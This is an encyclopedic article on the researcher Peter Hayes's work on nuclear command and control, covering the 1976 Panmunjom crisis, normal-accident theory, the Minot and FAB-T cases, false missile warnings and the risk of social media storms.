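# Peter Hayes on nuclear command and control, complexity and emerging technology

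## From Korean nuclear crises to the study of nuclear command

Peter Hayes is an Australian researcher on nuclear weapons and international security. In 1992 he and Lyuba Zarsky founded the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability, a small think tank in Berkeley, California, which he still directs. He is best known for his work on Korea. Since about 2015 he has also written about how governments control their nuclear weapons. He argues that the control systems of the nine nuclear-armed states now form a single linked system that nobody designed.

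Hayes was born in Melbourne in 1953. He studied history there, helped found Friends of the Earth Australia in the early 1970s, and earned a doctorate in energy and resources at Berkeley with a thesis on non-proliferation in Northeast Asia. In October 2022 the Nautilus Institute also listed him as an honorary professor at the University of Sydney's Centre for International Security Studies and a senior research adviser to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group that works on nuclear disarmament. He is not Peter L. Hays, who writes on space and nuclear command. Nautilus works on nuclear war, energy and climate change in the Asia-Pacific region. It publishes reports by its staff and outside writers, and uses the US Freedom of Information Act to obtain military documents, including one discussed below.

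### How a warning becomes an order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communication links that a state uses to direct its nuclear forces.

Suppose a submarine fires a missile at the United States. Satellites detect the heat of its exhaust, and ground radars pick it up as it rises above their horizon. Officers at a warning centre compare the two sets of data and judge whether they show an attack, a test or an equipment fault. If the attack may be real, they bring the president and senior advisers into a call. The president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, chooses among plans that military staff drew up long before. Codes sent with the order let missile, submarine and bomber crews check that it is genuine. The order travels by several channels, including aircraft that relay it to submarines at sea, because the attack may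 already have destroyed the usual ones.

Hayes (2015), in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, puts the time between early warning and detonation at 5 to 15 minutes for a submarine-launched missile. All of the steps above have to fit into that time. Other states arrange the steps differently, and not always as well. For example, Hayes noted that in early 2015 Russia had no working warning satellites and relied on ground radar alone.

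The US Defense Department divides this work into five functions: force planning, situation monitoring, decision-making, force direction and force management. In the example, the first four are the prepared plans, the sensors and analysts, the president's choice and the coded order. Force management is the daily work of training crews and keeping weapons safe and in the right hands. Hayes gives an example of how each function can fail. An event that planners never imagined can make every plan irrelevant. Several warning systems can give false alarms at once, leading commanders to raise the alert level. Investigators can mistake a nuclear accident for another state's attack. A communications link that serves both nuclear and conventional forces can fail at the critical moment, and poor training can lead to the loss of a warhead.

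Nuclear command systems face what specialists call the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and it must never go off otherwise. Measures that serve one demand tend to weaken the other. A lock that needs a code from the capital makes unauthorised use harder, but it also makes the weapon useless if an enemy destroys the capital first. A government that fears such a strike can authorise field commanders in advance, but it then has to trust every one of them.

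Von Hippel (2022), in *Possible Nuclear Use Cases in Northeast Asia*, defines positive control as the organisation and technology that reliably relay commands to use nuclear weapons, and negative control as whatever prevents their use by mistake. Writers on the subject usually include preventing unauthorised use in negative control as well.

### The Korean books and the poplar tree

Hayes came to these questions through history. *American Lake* (1987), written with Zarsky and Walden Bello, dealt with nuclear danger across the Pacific. *Pacific Powderkeg* (1990) focused on Korea, where the United States kept nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1991. Both books document occasions when the US government considered using nuclear weapons against opponents in Asia or tried to exploit the threat of using them.

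Hayes has returned to the crisis of August 1976 more often than to any other case. *The August 1976 Incident Revisited* (Hayes 2018) is a short essay introducing a much older study of the crisis by Colonel Conrad DeLateur of the US Marines. Nautilus had obtained the study under the Freedom of Information Act, and Hayes had already drawn on it for *Pacific Powderkeg*. The essay came out three years after his 2015 piece on NC3, but the research behind it is from the 1980s.

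The setting was the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, a small zone on the border where the two sides met for talks. Guards there had fought 25 times by July 1976, according to Nautilus's summary of DeLateur's *Murder at Panmunjom*. On 18 August, a party of American and South Korean soldiers set out to trim a poplar that blocked their view. North Korean soldiers attacked them and killed two American officers. The next day, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the alert level of American forces in Korea to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels. General Richard Stilwell, the American commander in Korea, then planned Operation Paul Bunyan, which would send a large force into the area to cut the tree down.

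By Hayes's account, the United States backed the men sent to cut down the tree by moving tactical nuclear weapons forward inside South Korea. It also gave Stilwell authority in advance to shell a North Korean barracks if soldiers from it interfered. Stilwell had the only two secure telephone lines into the country, and his staff put Styrofoam cups over the microphones so that the White House could hear the command post but could not speak to it. Hayes argues that shelling the barracks would very probably have restarted the Korean War, with nuclear artillery shells in the middle of the battlefield. North Korean troops might have seized them, or American commanders might have used them early to avoid losing them.

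Both negative and positive control were weak. Negative control depended on keeping the shells out of a battle that one general could start on his own authority. Positive control was weak because the president could not have sent Stilwell any order, including an order to stop, until someone took the cups off. Hayes adds, however, that Stilwell was confident he would have time to consult Washington before the war spread if shooting started. Stilwell was probably right, but the decision to consult would have been his.

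Hayes's phrase "Inflexible Response" reverses the name of flexible response, the American doctrine of the 1960s meant to give leaders a range of graded steps between surrender and all-out war. The phrase fits August 1976 well because the United States had many options short of nuclear use in theory, but in practice had tied a local reprisal to nuclear weapons that it might have had to use to avoid losing them.

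The American records support Hayes on the scale of the mobilisation, but less so on the odds of war. An intelligence briefing in the file of the National Security Council's *Minutes of WSAG Meeting, Held August 19, 1976* (1976) predicted that North Korea would answer a reprisal at the same level or somewhat below it, though the analysts would not rule out something worse. The same crisis committee met again six days later. The State Department's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* (1976) record Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, complaining that he had wanted to hit the barracks and had lost the argument. That proposal was to strike regardless of what the North Koreans did next, whereas Stilwell had authority to fire if they interfered. Kissinger was "positive they would not have hit back", but William Clements, who spoke for the Defense Department, thought they would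 have. Nobody in the released text discusses using nuclear weapons, although parts of it are still secret.

The North Koreans did not resist the tree-cutting, but soon afterwards they fired on an American helicopter and hit it. Stilwell could have treated that as an act of war and chose not to. Hayes's subtitle calls the crisis "the last nearly nuclear war in Korea", which is a stronger claim than these documents support. They do show that the president had given up control of decisions that could have led to nuclear war. DeLateur admired Stilwell's handling of the crisis and thought it a model of how to end one with the North.

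### The bombers and North Korean fear

The most visible nuclear element was the B-52 bomber. According to a classified history by Strategic Air Command (1977), which ran the American bomber force, three B-52s flew from Guam over South Korea without bombs, high enough for North Korean radar to detect them, and made simulated bombing runs timed to coincide with the felling of the tree. (Hayes dates the operation to 20 August, the command about a day later.) The flights were officially called "training sorties", but one of the command's generals later suggested that it would have been better to leave out the word "training", since the purpose was a show of force.

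Hayes (2013), in *Tactically Smart, Strategically Stupid*, writes that these flights continued for the next month, but according to Strategic Air Command's record they were over by 8 September, after less than three weeks. Hayes is mainly interested in how the flights affected North Korea. In Pyongyang in 1991, Major General Kim Yong Chol of the North Korean army told him that the military had particularly feared the B-52s and that a clash in August 1976 would have become a full-scale war. Hayes dates North Korea's serious push for nuclear weapons from this crisis.

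The interview is good evidence that the flights frightened North Korean officers. Kissinger had the same impression at the time, saying, "I have never seen the North Koreans so scared." The interview is much weaker evidence about the origin of the weapons programme, because Kim was speaking fifteen years later and had a strong incentive to blame American threats. He also traced the fear to conventional bombing, of North Korea in the 1950s and of Vietnam.

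### From Korea to command systems

Hayes's 2015 essay connects the Korean history to the study of NC3. He lists August 1976 among the occasions when American leaders considered using nuclear weapons and backed off, and he cites both of his earlier books for the details. He focuses on East Asia and puts Korea first among the places where conventional fighting could turn nuclear. He also gives the example of the March 2011 earthquake off Japan, which cut or damaged eight undersea cables and took down most American military communications to Korea. He asks what would have happened if a war had begun that week.

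The crisis in the 2015 essay, in which leaders backed off, is in some tension with the near nuclear war in the 2018 account. The two accounts fit together if the danger lay less in what President Ford intended than in matters of NC3, such as who held the weapons, who had authority to fire and who could reach whom by telephone. Hayes's best Korean example was already about command, though he does not describe his change of subject in this way. The citations show continuity between the two subjects, but not that one led to the other.

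### Imagining nuclear use in Northeast Asia

The third strand of the regional work began in May 2021, when the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), by its own account, joined Nautilus and the Research Center for Nuclear Weapons Abolition at Nagasaki University (RECNA) in a three-year project on the risk of nuclear use in Northeast Asia. The partners planned to devise "use cases" in the first year, estimate the consequences of some of them in the second, and work on policy in the third.

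A use case here is a detailed story that begins when someone detonates a nuclear weapon in an attack. According to von Hippel, the primary author of the first-year report, about thirty experts met online in July 2021 to propose cases. Some of them wrote background papers, project staff developed the ideas, and a larger workshop reviewed the results in October. Each case had to take place between 2025 and 2030, involve Korea in some way, and specify who fires first and why, at what target, with what weapon, and who responds. The staff chose cases for variety and plausibility, which they distinguished from probability. To be plausible, a case needed actors capable of carrying out its steps and, where possible, some precedent.

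Von Hippel groups the cases under 15 headings, several with two or three variants. The online introduction to the Nautilus Institute's *Possible Nuclear Use Cases in Northeast Asia* (2022) gives a total of 21, and the institute's entry for the second-year report gives 30. Most of the difference probably comes from how variants are counted.

Under five of the fifteen headings, North Korea fires first, and under another five the United States does, with or without South Korea. In one case, North Korea grows frustrated with stalled talks and detonates a weapon on a South Korean target of little value to show that it can. In another, a Russian submarine crew on high alert mistakes an exercise or a missile test for an attack and fires at an American base on Okinawa. The case closest to Hayes's writing on NC3 is "Dead Hand Error". A solar storm knocks out some Russian warning radars during a period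 of tension, and an automated launch system then misreads a South Korean space launch and fires on American bases in South Korea.

Von Hippel finds that many of the cases depend on one side misreading the other, on a leader's personality, or on failed communication between enemies, between allies or inside a single military. The recommendations that follow are reliable lines between adversaries, backup controls against unauthorised launch, and clear orders for commanders who lose contact with their capital. These are sensible, but the experts wrote the stories, so the frequency of misreading in them reflects what the experts already worried about and is not independent evidence about how nuclear wars start. Von Hippel calls the cases thought experiments and says they are not forecasts.

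The second-year report, from March 2023, estimated the humanitarian effects of five cases. For the third year, *What Should Be Done?* (Jackson 2024) covered practical policies for avoiding nuclear war, with advice for the governments of Japan, the two Koreas, the United States and China.

Hayes sat on the steering committee, contributed to the first report and co-wrote the second with seven others. Van Jackson, a political scientist in New Zealand, wrote the third. The first report shows traces of Hayes's earlier work. It cites his January 2018 essay on terrorism and inadvertent nuclear war and includes cases in which terrorists detonate a weapon. The staff also used the failure of positive or negative control as one criterion for selecting cases. But von Hippel warns against ascribing the cases to any one person, and because some thirty experts supplied ideas, there is no way to tell how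 many cases began with Hayes.

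## Why linked command systems can fail when each part works

A nuclear-armed state that fears an attack may disperse its bombers to protect them. A rival's satellites detect the movement, its analysts report it correctly, and its leaders raise the alert level of their missiles as a precaution. The first state then detects that change and responds. Each step has made war more likely, even though both command systems have worked as designed.

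In his 2015 essay, Hayes argues that the American and Soviet command systems together formed a "system of systems" that could have failed, and so led to nuclear war, even if every component had worked. He calls today's nine linked command systems the meta-system.

### The steps of the argument

Hayes starts with trigger events, the errors, accidents or outside acts that could push states in a crisis towards nuclear use. He lists five kinds: organisations follow badly designed procedures or ignore good ones; leaders decide on flawed information; a component of a weapon, sensor or communications system fails; a nuclear weapon detonates by accident; or a state loses control of a warhead, perhaps to terrorists. Cold War governments recognised each danger and managed it, sometimes with luck. Hayes worries more about several trigger events coinciding in a crisis, when leaders already fear a strike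 on themselves and doubt they can keep control of their forces.

A trigger event causes damage by disrupting one of the five NC3 functions, which range from force planning to force management. An adversary may also notice the disruption and misread it. For example, Hayes suggests that if American commanders used a general military network instead of the relay aircraft that serve the submarines, an adversary might take this as a sign that a nuclear strike was coming.

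The example depends on nuclear and conventional forces sharing equipment, the part of the argument Hayes develops most. Since the early 1990s the US military has built wide networks for its conventional forces, while its nuclear forces have still relied largely on telephone and teletype links. The Pentagon is now connecting the two, so a fault or intrusion in one can spread to the other. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, a lecture to a seminar at Middlebury, Hayes (2018) adds that in China the same personnel operate nuclear and conventional missiles, and that the DF-21 can carry either kind of warhead. American strikes on conventional missiles in a war over Taiwan could therefore also destroy nuclear ones. Hayes thinks a nuclear war today would most probably grow out of a regional conventional war.

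Last, Hayes considers the interaction between states and counts the pairs that threaten each other with nuclear weapons. There were seven such pairs at the height of the Cold War, ten just before Pakistan went nuclear in 1998, and sixteen by 2015. He treats each Cold War alliance as one bloc and leaves out one-way threats, such as Israel's against states without nuclear weapons.

Hayes also argues that the design of a national system affects how far an error travels. American regional and service commands had some independence from one another, which limited the spread of errors, whereas the centralised Soviet system spread them quickly. He gives no Soviet case to support this, and the American evidence is mixed. In 1979 a false warning appeared on the screens of several American command centres at once.

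Independence also has dangers, as General Stilwell's authority in August 1976 showed. During the Cuban missile crisis, a base in California launched an unarmed test missile without senior leaders' knowledge, while crews were arming the other missiles there. A decentralised command may keep its errors from spreading and still let a subordinate send an alarming signal to the other side.

### Two readings of the American record

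Hayes draws on four scholars of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that we should expect serious accidents in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, and he called them "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, so operators have little time to correct a mistake. Extra safety devices do not always help, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest.

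The political scientist Todd La Porte studied high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious failures. Hayes adopts his point that culture and unwritten knowledge matter as much as equipment. Scott Sagan of Stanford tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He concluded that the arsenal may have made deliberate war less likely but had made accidental war more likely.

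In his lecture, Hayes shows how the two schools interpret the same record. High-reliability theorists see leaders committed to safety, well-trained crews, duplicate sensors and enough slack to recover from near misses. They conclude that the system is safe from day to day and even safer in a crisis. Normal-accident theorists expect an accident eventually, because they see weapons stored close to command equipment, long communication lines that an enemy or a fault can cut, heavy secrecy with little oversight, and "bugs" in software and procedures.

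The schools disagree mainly about how much time operators have and whether a near miss shows skill or luck. The absence of an accidental nuclear war cannot settle this, because both schools can explain it and a few decades is a short time to look for a very rare event.

The fourth scholar, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most useful for Hayes's central claim. In her work, parts that each meet their specification can still interact in ways that cause an accident. Hayes's example is a mid-air collision between airliners. Leveson treats such interactions as a problem that better design can reduce, and she wants less technology in NC3. Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that engineers averted nuclear catastrophe in the past by using conservative techniques and keeping needlessly complex software out of critical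 functions.

### Minot and FAB-T

In August 2007 the US Air Force flew six nuclear warheads from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without knowing it. The crews meant to move cruise missiles without their warheads. Hayes lists six mistakes, drawing on the Air Force's own investigation:

1. Staff failed to label a trailer, because the base had loose procedures for storing nuclear and conventional weapons.
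2. Munitions and maintenance staff failed to coordinate a late change in which missiles to send.
3. The munitions crew did not follow the checklist for confirming that the missiles were non-nuclear.
4. Neither did the crew that handled them, and the load went past security unchecked.
5. The aircraft's crew chief signed for the missiles without inspecting them.
6. The bomber's radar navigator checked only one missile, which was a non-nuclear one.

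The warheads stayed on the aircraft for 36 hours without the required protection, and nobody reported them missing.

Minot shows that six checks can protect much less than they seem to if each person relies on the others. However, it is a poor example of a system failing while each part works, because at every stage somebody did not do the job. The system was also not tightly coupled, since people had many hours to notice. The case fits La Porte's concern with culture better than Perrow's theory. Hayes notes that a four-star general was responsible for nuclear weapons at US Strategic Command in 2002, and that by 2008 the senior officer was a lieutenant colonel. The Air Force responded by creating a single command for its nuclear forces and banning the storage of nuclear-armed missiles in the same building as other missiles.

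Hayes's other case is the Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T), a set of ground and aircraft terminals through which the president and commanders can send orders by satellite. Its developers wrote about 1.3 million lines of code over eight years. In September 2011, more than a hundred reports of software faults were still open, and engineers were finding new faults about as fast as they closed old ones.

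Later tests found that the software sometimes blocked nuclear orders or corrupted their content. The contractor made repairs, and a retest in June 2015 showed that most had worked but revealed new faults. In early 2016 the terminals still fell short of the required reliability. The Pentagon had changed the lead contractor from Boeing to Raytheon in 2014, so the faults of 2011 and 2015 may not come from the same code. FAB-T is good evidence that complex software is hard to make reliable. But testers caught these faults, and the faults don't show how one state's system affects another's.

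### More sites, more complexity

Complexity also has a military use, as one of Hayes's calculations shows. He starts from a 1987 study in which Ashton Carter, later the US Defense Secretary, estimated that the Soviet Union would have to hit 730 American command sites, 143 of the highest priority and 587 of the second. Hayes assumes that this notional figure from the mid-1980s still holds. He then adds the missiles and bombers that the United States planned to have in 2018 and assigns two warheads to each target.

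| Targets | Number | Warheads at two each |
|---|---|---|
| Command sites (notional, mid-1980s) | 730 | 1,460 |
| Missiles and bombers (2018) | 794 | 1,588 |
| Total | 1,524 | 3,048 |

Hayes says Moscow has 1,862 deployed strategic warheads, far fewer than 3,048. He infers that when arsenals shrink, adding command sites and links that can survive an attack is a powerful way to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He also suggests trading warheads for better command systems.

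The sum overstates the attacker's task because the 794 includes bombers that share bases and 280 missiles on submarines, which each carry many missiles and would be hard to find at sea. The 454 land-based launchers and 730 command sites alone would take 2,368 warheads, still more than 1,862. But the total would fall below 1,862 if there were fewer than about 477 command sites, and nobody outside government knows the true number. An attacker might also settle for the 143 most important sites, which would take only 286 warheads. Carter thought that even a much larger attack would not prevent retaliation, because airborne command posts would survive.

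The larger difficulty is that every added site or link can interact with the rest of the system. In the same lecture, Hayes repeats Sagan's advice to cut complexity and needless redundancy, and Carter's warning that too many sensors can make false warnings more likely. The United States already had 107 separate NC3 systems in 2017, according to the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Adding sites may protect the system against attack but increase the risk of error, which is the always/never dilemma again, this time caused by complexity instead of locks and codes. Hayes does not say how many sites could be added before they made the system more prone to error.

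### The Stanford workshop

In January 2019, Nautilus, Stanford's Preventive Defense Project and Technology for Global Security held a two-day workshop on NC3 at the Hoover Institution. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) gives the attendance as fifty experts in one passage and as about thirty, plus observers from government agencies, in another. The participants included military officers, engineers, lawyers and historians. They met under a rule of anonymity, so readers often cannot tell a shared view from one person's remark.

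The report's general findings support Hayes's concerns. States have no common standards for how well NC3 should perform, and nobody has a good understanding of how several nuclear-armed states would interact in a crisis. Complexity is growing within and between national systems, and commanders cannot fully understand their own systems. The report calls modernisation urgent, especially in the United States. One participant felt "terror" that modernisation would add too much complexity, while others thought engineers could build radically simpler systems that would still let a president give orders under attack.

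The number of NC3 systems depends on the definition. Hayes and colleagues count fourteen states with such systems: the nine nuclear-armed states, plus Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, which have roles in delivering American weapons under NATO. They count fifteen systems by including South Africa's dismantled one. In *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, the Yale political scientist Bracken (2019) counts at least eighteen countries because he includes Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan, which help the United States with warning, intelligence or missile defence. The higher count fits Hayes's argument better, since a radar in Japan can affect a decision in Washington even though Japan has no nuclear weapons.

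Bracken also reaches Hayes's main conclusion, that governments may design their national systems rationally but no single actor designs the global one. He adds that leaders often do not know the state of their own forces. In 1961 officers assured Robert McNamara, the new Defense Secretary, that the nuclear forces were safe and reliable. An assistant McNamara sent to check found poorly fitted locks on warheads and widespread violations of the rule that two people must be present. Bracken's agreement with Hayes is not independent confirmation, because Hayes has drawn on Bracken's work since the beginning, and Bracken, La Porte and Leveson commented on drafts of the 2015 essay.

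### Does better NC3 always make war less likely?

John Harvey, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear programmes, argued for modernisation at the workshop. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, Harvey (2019) argues that an NC3 system helps to deter attack if adversaries know it can survive one. The existing American system dates largely from the Cold War, when planners expected it to be intact at the start of a nuclear war. In a future war, cyberattacks, strikes on satellites and long-range conventional missiles might damage it before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

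Harvey's first priority is to repair the old system, above all the "thin line" that must work after the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. His second is to design a new system and field it over 10 to 15 years. During the Cold War, he writes, a president faced a "multiple choice test" among prepared attack plans. After a limited nuclear strike, a president would face an "essay test" and need to consult allies, compare conventional and nuclear responses, and perhaps talk to the enemy. That requires secure voice, video and data links far beyond what the old system provides. The Pentagon planned to spend $20.3 billion on nuclear command and control from 2017 to 2021, about $4 billion a year.

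Hayes does not oppose modernisation, but he doubts that it always helps. He argues that if one state improves its own organisation inside a larger system that spreads errors, the overall chance of escalation could rise. The synthesis report likewise raises the question of whether too much resilience could increase the risk of nuclear war, but does not explain how. One possibility is that leaders who trust their command system to survive would be more willing to try a limited nuclear strike.

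The more practical disagreement is over whether to give the president more information, as Harvey wants. Hayes argues that when a decision has to come within minutes, more data is only partly useful and can create false confidence. Each is right about a different kind of crisis. Harvey's links would be valuable in a limited war that unfolds over hours or days, but much less useful to a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning. They would also add the kind of complex software that caused trouble in FAB-T.

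### Nobody has measured the coupling

Hayes's claim about the meta-system depends on how tightly national systems are coupled, which nobody has measured. In the lecture, he lists this measurement as a research question and credits Sagan with raising the problem in a footnote. Sagan could not study the combined American and Soviet system because he lacked access to the Soviet side. Carter had asked in 1987 how the lessons of normal accidents applied to the two countries' combined forces, but did not pursue the question.

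The count of sixteen threat relationships shows who threatens whom, but it doesn't measure coupling, which depends on how likely an alert in one state is to cause an alert in another, and how fast. Two states with missiles ready to launch could be more dangerous than ten pairs that store their warheads separately. Hayes's lecture suggests that coupling may have loosened since the Cold War. Using Perrow's scheme, he describes a shift from a "complicated" world, where unpredictable effects come quickly, to a "splintered" one, where they come after a delay. He then asks whether the world is moving back to being complicated, or is both at once.

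Bracken proposes stress tests like those regulators apply to banks, and simulations in which each state follows its own rules and reacts to the others. The RAND Corporation researcher Paul Davis built models of this type in the 1980s. Such a model could show which alert rules would lead to a spiral, but not whether governments would follow those rules in a real crisis. There is also little historical data to check it against. Bracken notes that American bombers went on full airborne alert only once, during the Cuban missile crisis. The meta-system is a plausible account of how war could start, but until someone finds a way to measure it, we cannot use it to judge whether the danger has grown.

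### Separating and slowing

Hayes proposes two main remedies, one for each property in Perrow's theory. The first is separation, which reduces complexity. States would keep nuclear weapons apart from conventional ones, warheads apart from missiles, and nuclear command links and sensors apart from those that serve conventional forces. They would also agree on rules to keep their forces at a distance from each other. The second is slowing down, which reduces coupling. States would build command systems that give leaders more time, and neutral bodies would supply information all sides could trust, for example from United Nations satellites.

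Harvey supports part of the first remedy. A state fighting a conventional war might attack a satellite that carries its enemy's battlefield messages. If that satellite also carries nuclear orders, the enemy may think a nuclear strike is coming. Harvey therefore sees a benefit in moving other work off the satellites that support nuclear command. But separate systems cost more, and an attacker would know exactly what to hit if a satellite had only a nuclear role. Storing warheads apart from missiles has a drawback too, because a state that brought them together in a crisis might appear to be preparing an attack. Hayes concedes that separation would not protect the thin wartime links that nuclear forces would still depend on. The synthesis report, which he co-wrote, describes full separation as unlikely because states have good military reasons to share equipment. Davis (2019), in *What Do We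 Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, is also sceptical of it, though he does not explain why.

Davis is much more favourable to slowing. He argues that the United States could reasonably wait many hours before responding to a surprise nuclear attack, and that it should allow missiles to be launched on warning of an attack only as an option under extreme alert, never as the default. His support is notable because he favours modernising the arsenal and opposes further cuts to it.

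The main drawback of waiting is that the president may lose the land-based missiles. Harvey thinks this matters less than it once did, since each of those missiles now carries a single warhead and a growing share of American warheads is on submarines. He still worries that a cruise missile fired at Washington from a submarine close to the coast could kill the president with little or no warning. Waiting would be far riskier for states without forces that can survive a first strike. Participants at the Stanford workshop thought that Pakistan is under pressure to use its weapons early in a war with India because they are vulnerable.

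## How false alarms and third parties could start an unintended war

On 9 November 1979, the screens at four American command centres showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. One was the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the missile warning system. Ten fighters took off. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found no sign of an attack, and ended the alert after six minutes. The president's airborne command post also took off, but only after NORAD had declared the alarm false.

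In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) blame a false alert on simulated attack data that entered NORAD's computer by mistake. In his 2018 lecture, Hayes cites Scott Sagan's research to add that technicians were testing software on a new computer that also ran the live displays, and that NORAD could never reproduce the error. He sees a parallel with today's modernisation, which adds new software and sensors to an old warning system.

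### Why a second warning may add nothing

Warning officers guard against false alarms mainly by comparing satellite data with radar data. RAND points out that either can be wrong, so the officers look for an event that appears on both at once.

In 1979 the false data entered the warning system after the sensors, in equipment that served all four centres. Something similar happened in June 1980, when a faulty chip corrupted the test messages that NORAD constantly sent the other centres. These messages had zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon realised the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the attack pattern made no sense, and different centres were seeing different numbers.

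Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was not close to nuclear war, because people caught the machine's error. But they ask whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 were serious enough to involve senior commanders. Two came from NORAD's own equipment, one from a falling rocket body and one from a Soviet training launch. None reached the last stage, which involves the president.

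Ashton Carter, whose 1987 study Hayes summarises in the lecture, thought that conflicting sensor data were "not an aberration, but the norm". Satellites and radars could disagree even during a real attack, so disagreement does not prove that an alarm is false. Adding sensors can make this worse, because they produce more conflicting reports and need more processing equipment, in which a single fault can corrupt all the reports.

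Two warnings are much stronger evidence of an attack if they are independent. The numbers in the following example are invented and come from neither Carter nor Hayes. Suppose that the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 10,000, and that each warning source detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. In a million such moments there would be 100 attacks. The first source would detect 99 of them and give 9,999 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 1% of the time. A second, independent source would confirm 98 of the real alarms and only about 100 of the false ones, so two alarms together would make an attack about 50% likely. If the second source only repeated the first, the likelihood would stay at about 1%.

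| Warning | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 10,000 beforehand | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100 beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | about 1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | about 50% | 99% |
| One alarm and an echo of it | about 1% | 50% |

The last column shows why Hayes worries most about errors during a crisis. If leaders already think an attack is fairly likely, one false alarm can leave them as convinced that it is happening as two would on an ordinary day.

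Independent errors can also coincide. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet satellite appeared on the screen of a radar in New Jersey while its operators were running a software test that simulated a launch from Cuba. The operators reported a missile heading for Florida. Other radars that could have checked the report were not working, and officers learned it was false only when no explosion followed.

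### False alarms on social media

Hayes (2018), in *Reducing the Risk That Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War*, considers a newer source of misleading evidence. He calls a rapid spread of online messages a social media storm, and he asks how another state's warning analysts might read one. He lists four recent false alarms:

- In August 2017, people in Guam received an accidental "civil danger warning".
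- In September 2017, American military families in South Korea received fake orders to leave the country.
- On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way.
- Three days later, Japan's public broadcaster sent out a mistaken warning of a North Korean missile.

The Hawaii alarm lasted 38 minutes, and Route Fifty's *Hawaii and the Horror of Human Error* (2018) does not count it among the nuclear close calls. Hayes also worries less about the panic than about what an adversary might conclude, so he ranks the fake evacuation order as the most dangerous of the four. North Korean analysts probably treat an evacuation of American civilians as a sign that the United States is about to attack. By contrast, North Korea's leaders knew they had not fired at Hawaii or Japan, though Hayes thinks such an alert might still make them suspect a deception.

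This ranking is reasonable, but Hayes has no evidence of how North Korea read the order, or that anyone there saw it. In *Social Media Arrives on the Nuclear Stage*, Hayes (2019) acknowledges that the American command in Korea quickly denied the report, which dampened its effect. He also gives two weaker cases. In November 2017, US Strategic Command tweeted an error-filled article about American nuclear forces. In December, the United States called off a planned missile test and launched a different missile the same day without announcing it.

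Hayes sorts reports about a possible attack by whether they assert it, deny it or are contested, and by whether they are true, false or a mixture. The scheme is mainly useful for showing that states may classify the same report differently. After a false alarm in the United States, Washington would know there was no attack, North Korea might believe there was one, and China might see a disputed report with some truth in it. Silence can also mislead. If posts from an area with missile bases suddenly stop, an analyst may suspect that the government has cut communications to hide a launch.

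States with weak sensors are the most exposed to false alarms. The United States can compare a rumour with data from its satellites and radars almost immediately. North Korea has no long-range sensors, so the first sign of approaching bombers might be a post on Twitter. Its officials may also assume that prominent Americans speak for their government, as prominent North Koreans do. In December 2017 Elon Musk joked that the trail of a SpaceX rocket was a "nuclear alien UFO from North Korea". Hayes thinks North Korean officials might have taken this as a message from the US government.

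Hayes doubts that it would be enough for social media companies to deny false reports, because a state launching a real attack could flood the same platforms with denials. A suspicious analyst might then wonder why so many people were denying it. The companies' usual methods, such as closing accounts and promoting replies, also take days or weeks.

The earlier calculation helps explain the danger. If thousands of posts about an attack all repeat one mistaken alert, they provide no more evidence than that alert alone, even though they may look like the accounts of thousands of witnesses.

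### The 2018 workshop

In October 2018, Nautilus and two partners held a workshop in California on the problem. The workshop report, Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), adopts the working assumption that social media has only a marginal effect. On this assumption, no commander would launch because of a post, but posts might shift an assessment from "no attack" to "possible attack" when other evidence already pointed that way. The organisers admit the assumption may not be sound.

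Participants first looked at online campaigns in other fields. One speaker had found that 1,631 Twitter accounts sent more than two-thirds of the anti-Semitic tweets aimed at journalists. Participants concluded that small groups can spread fear quickly. According to the report, it is "almost inevitable" that someone will try to provoke a nuclear attack this way, and such campaigns are likely to reach people who assess warnings. The evidence about harassment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, since warning analysts have other sources and are trained to weigh them.

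In the second part, called "speed scenarios", small teams each received a crisis set in 2021, added complications, and devised a "circuit breaker" that could stop it. The crises involved the United States and North Korea, India and Pakistan, NATO and Russia, and China and Taiwan. In the Taiwan scenario, an American satellite detects two missile launches from China, but no posts about them appear in China. The CIA cannot tell whether censors have removed the posts or the satellite is wrong.

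All four teams relied on direct contact between people the leaders trusted. Other remedies included slowing the spread of messages and getting facts from a neutral body. These remedies reflect what the participants thought sensible, but the exercise did not test whether they would work, because the teams wrote both the crises and the solutions.

Neither Hayes nor the workshop report names a case in which social media changed a state warning system's assessment. According to the report, Twitter feeds appear on monitors at US Strategic Command, but their role in assessing threats is unknown. The report also mentions 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in the American system from 1977 to 1984, almost three a week, long before social media.

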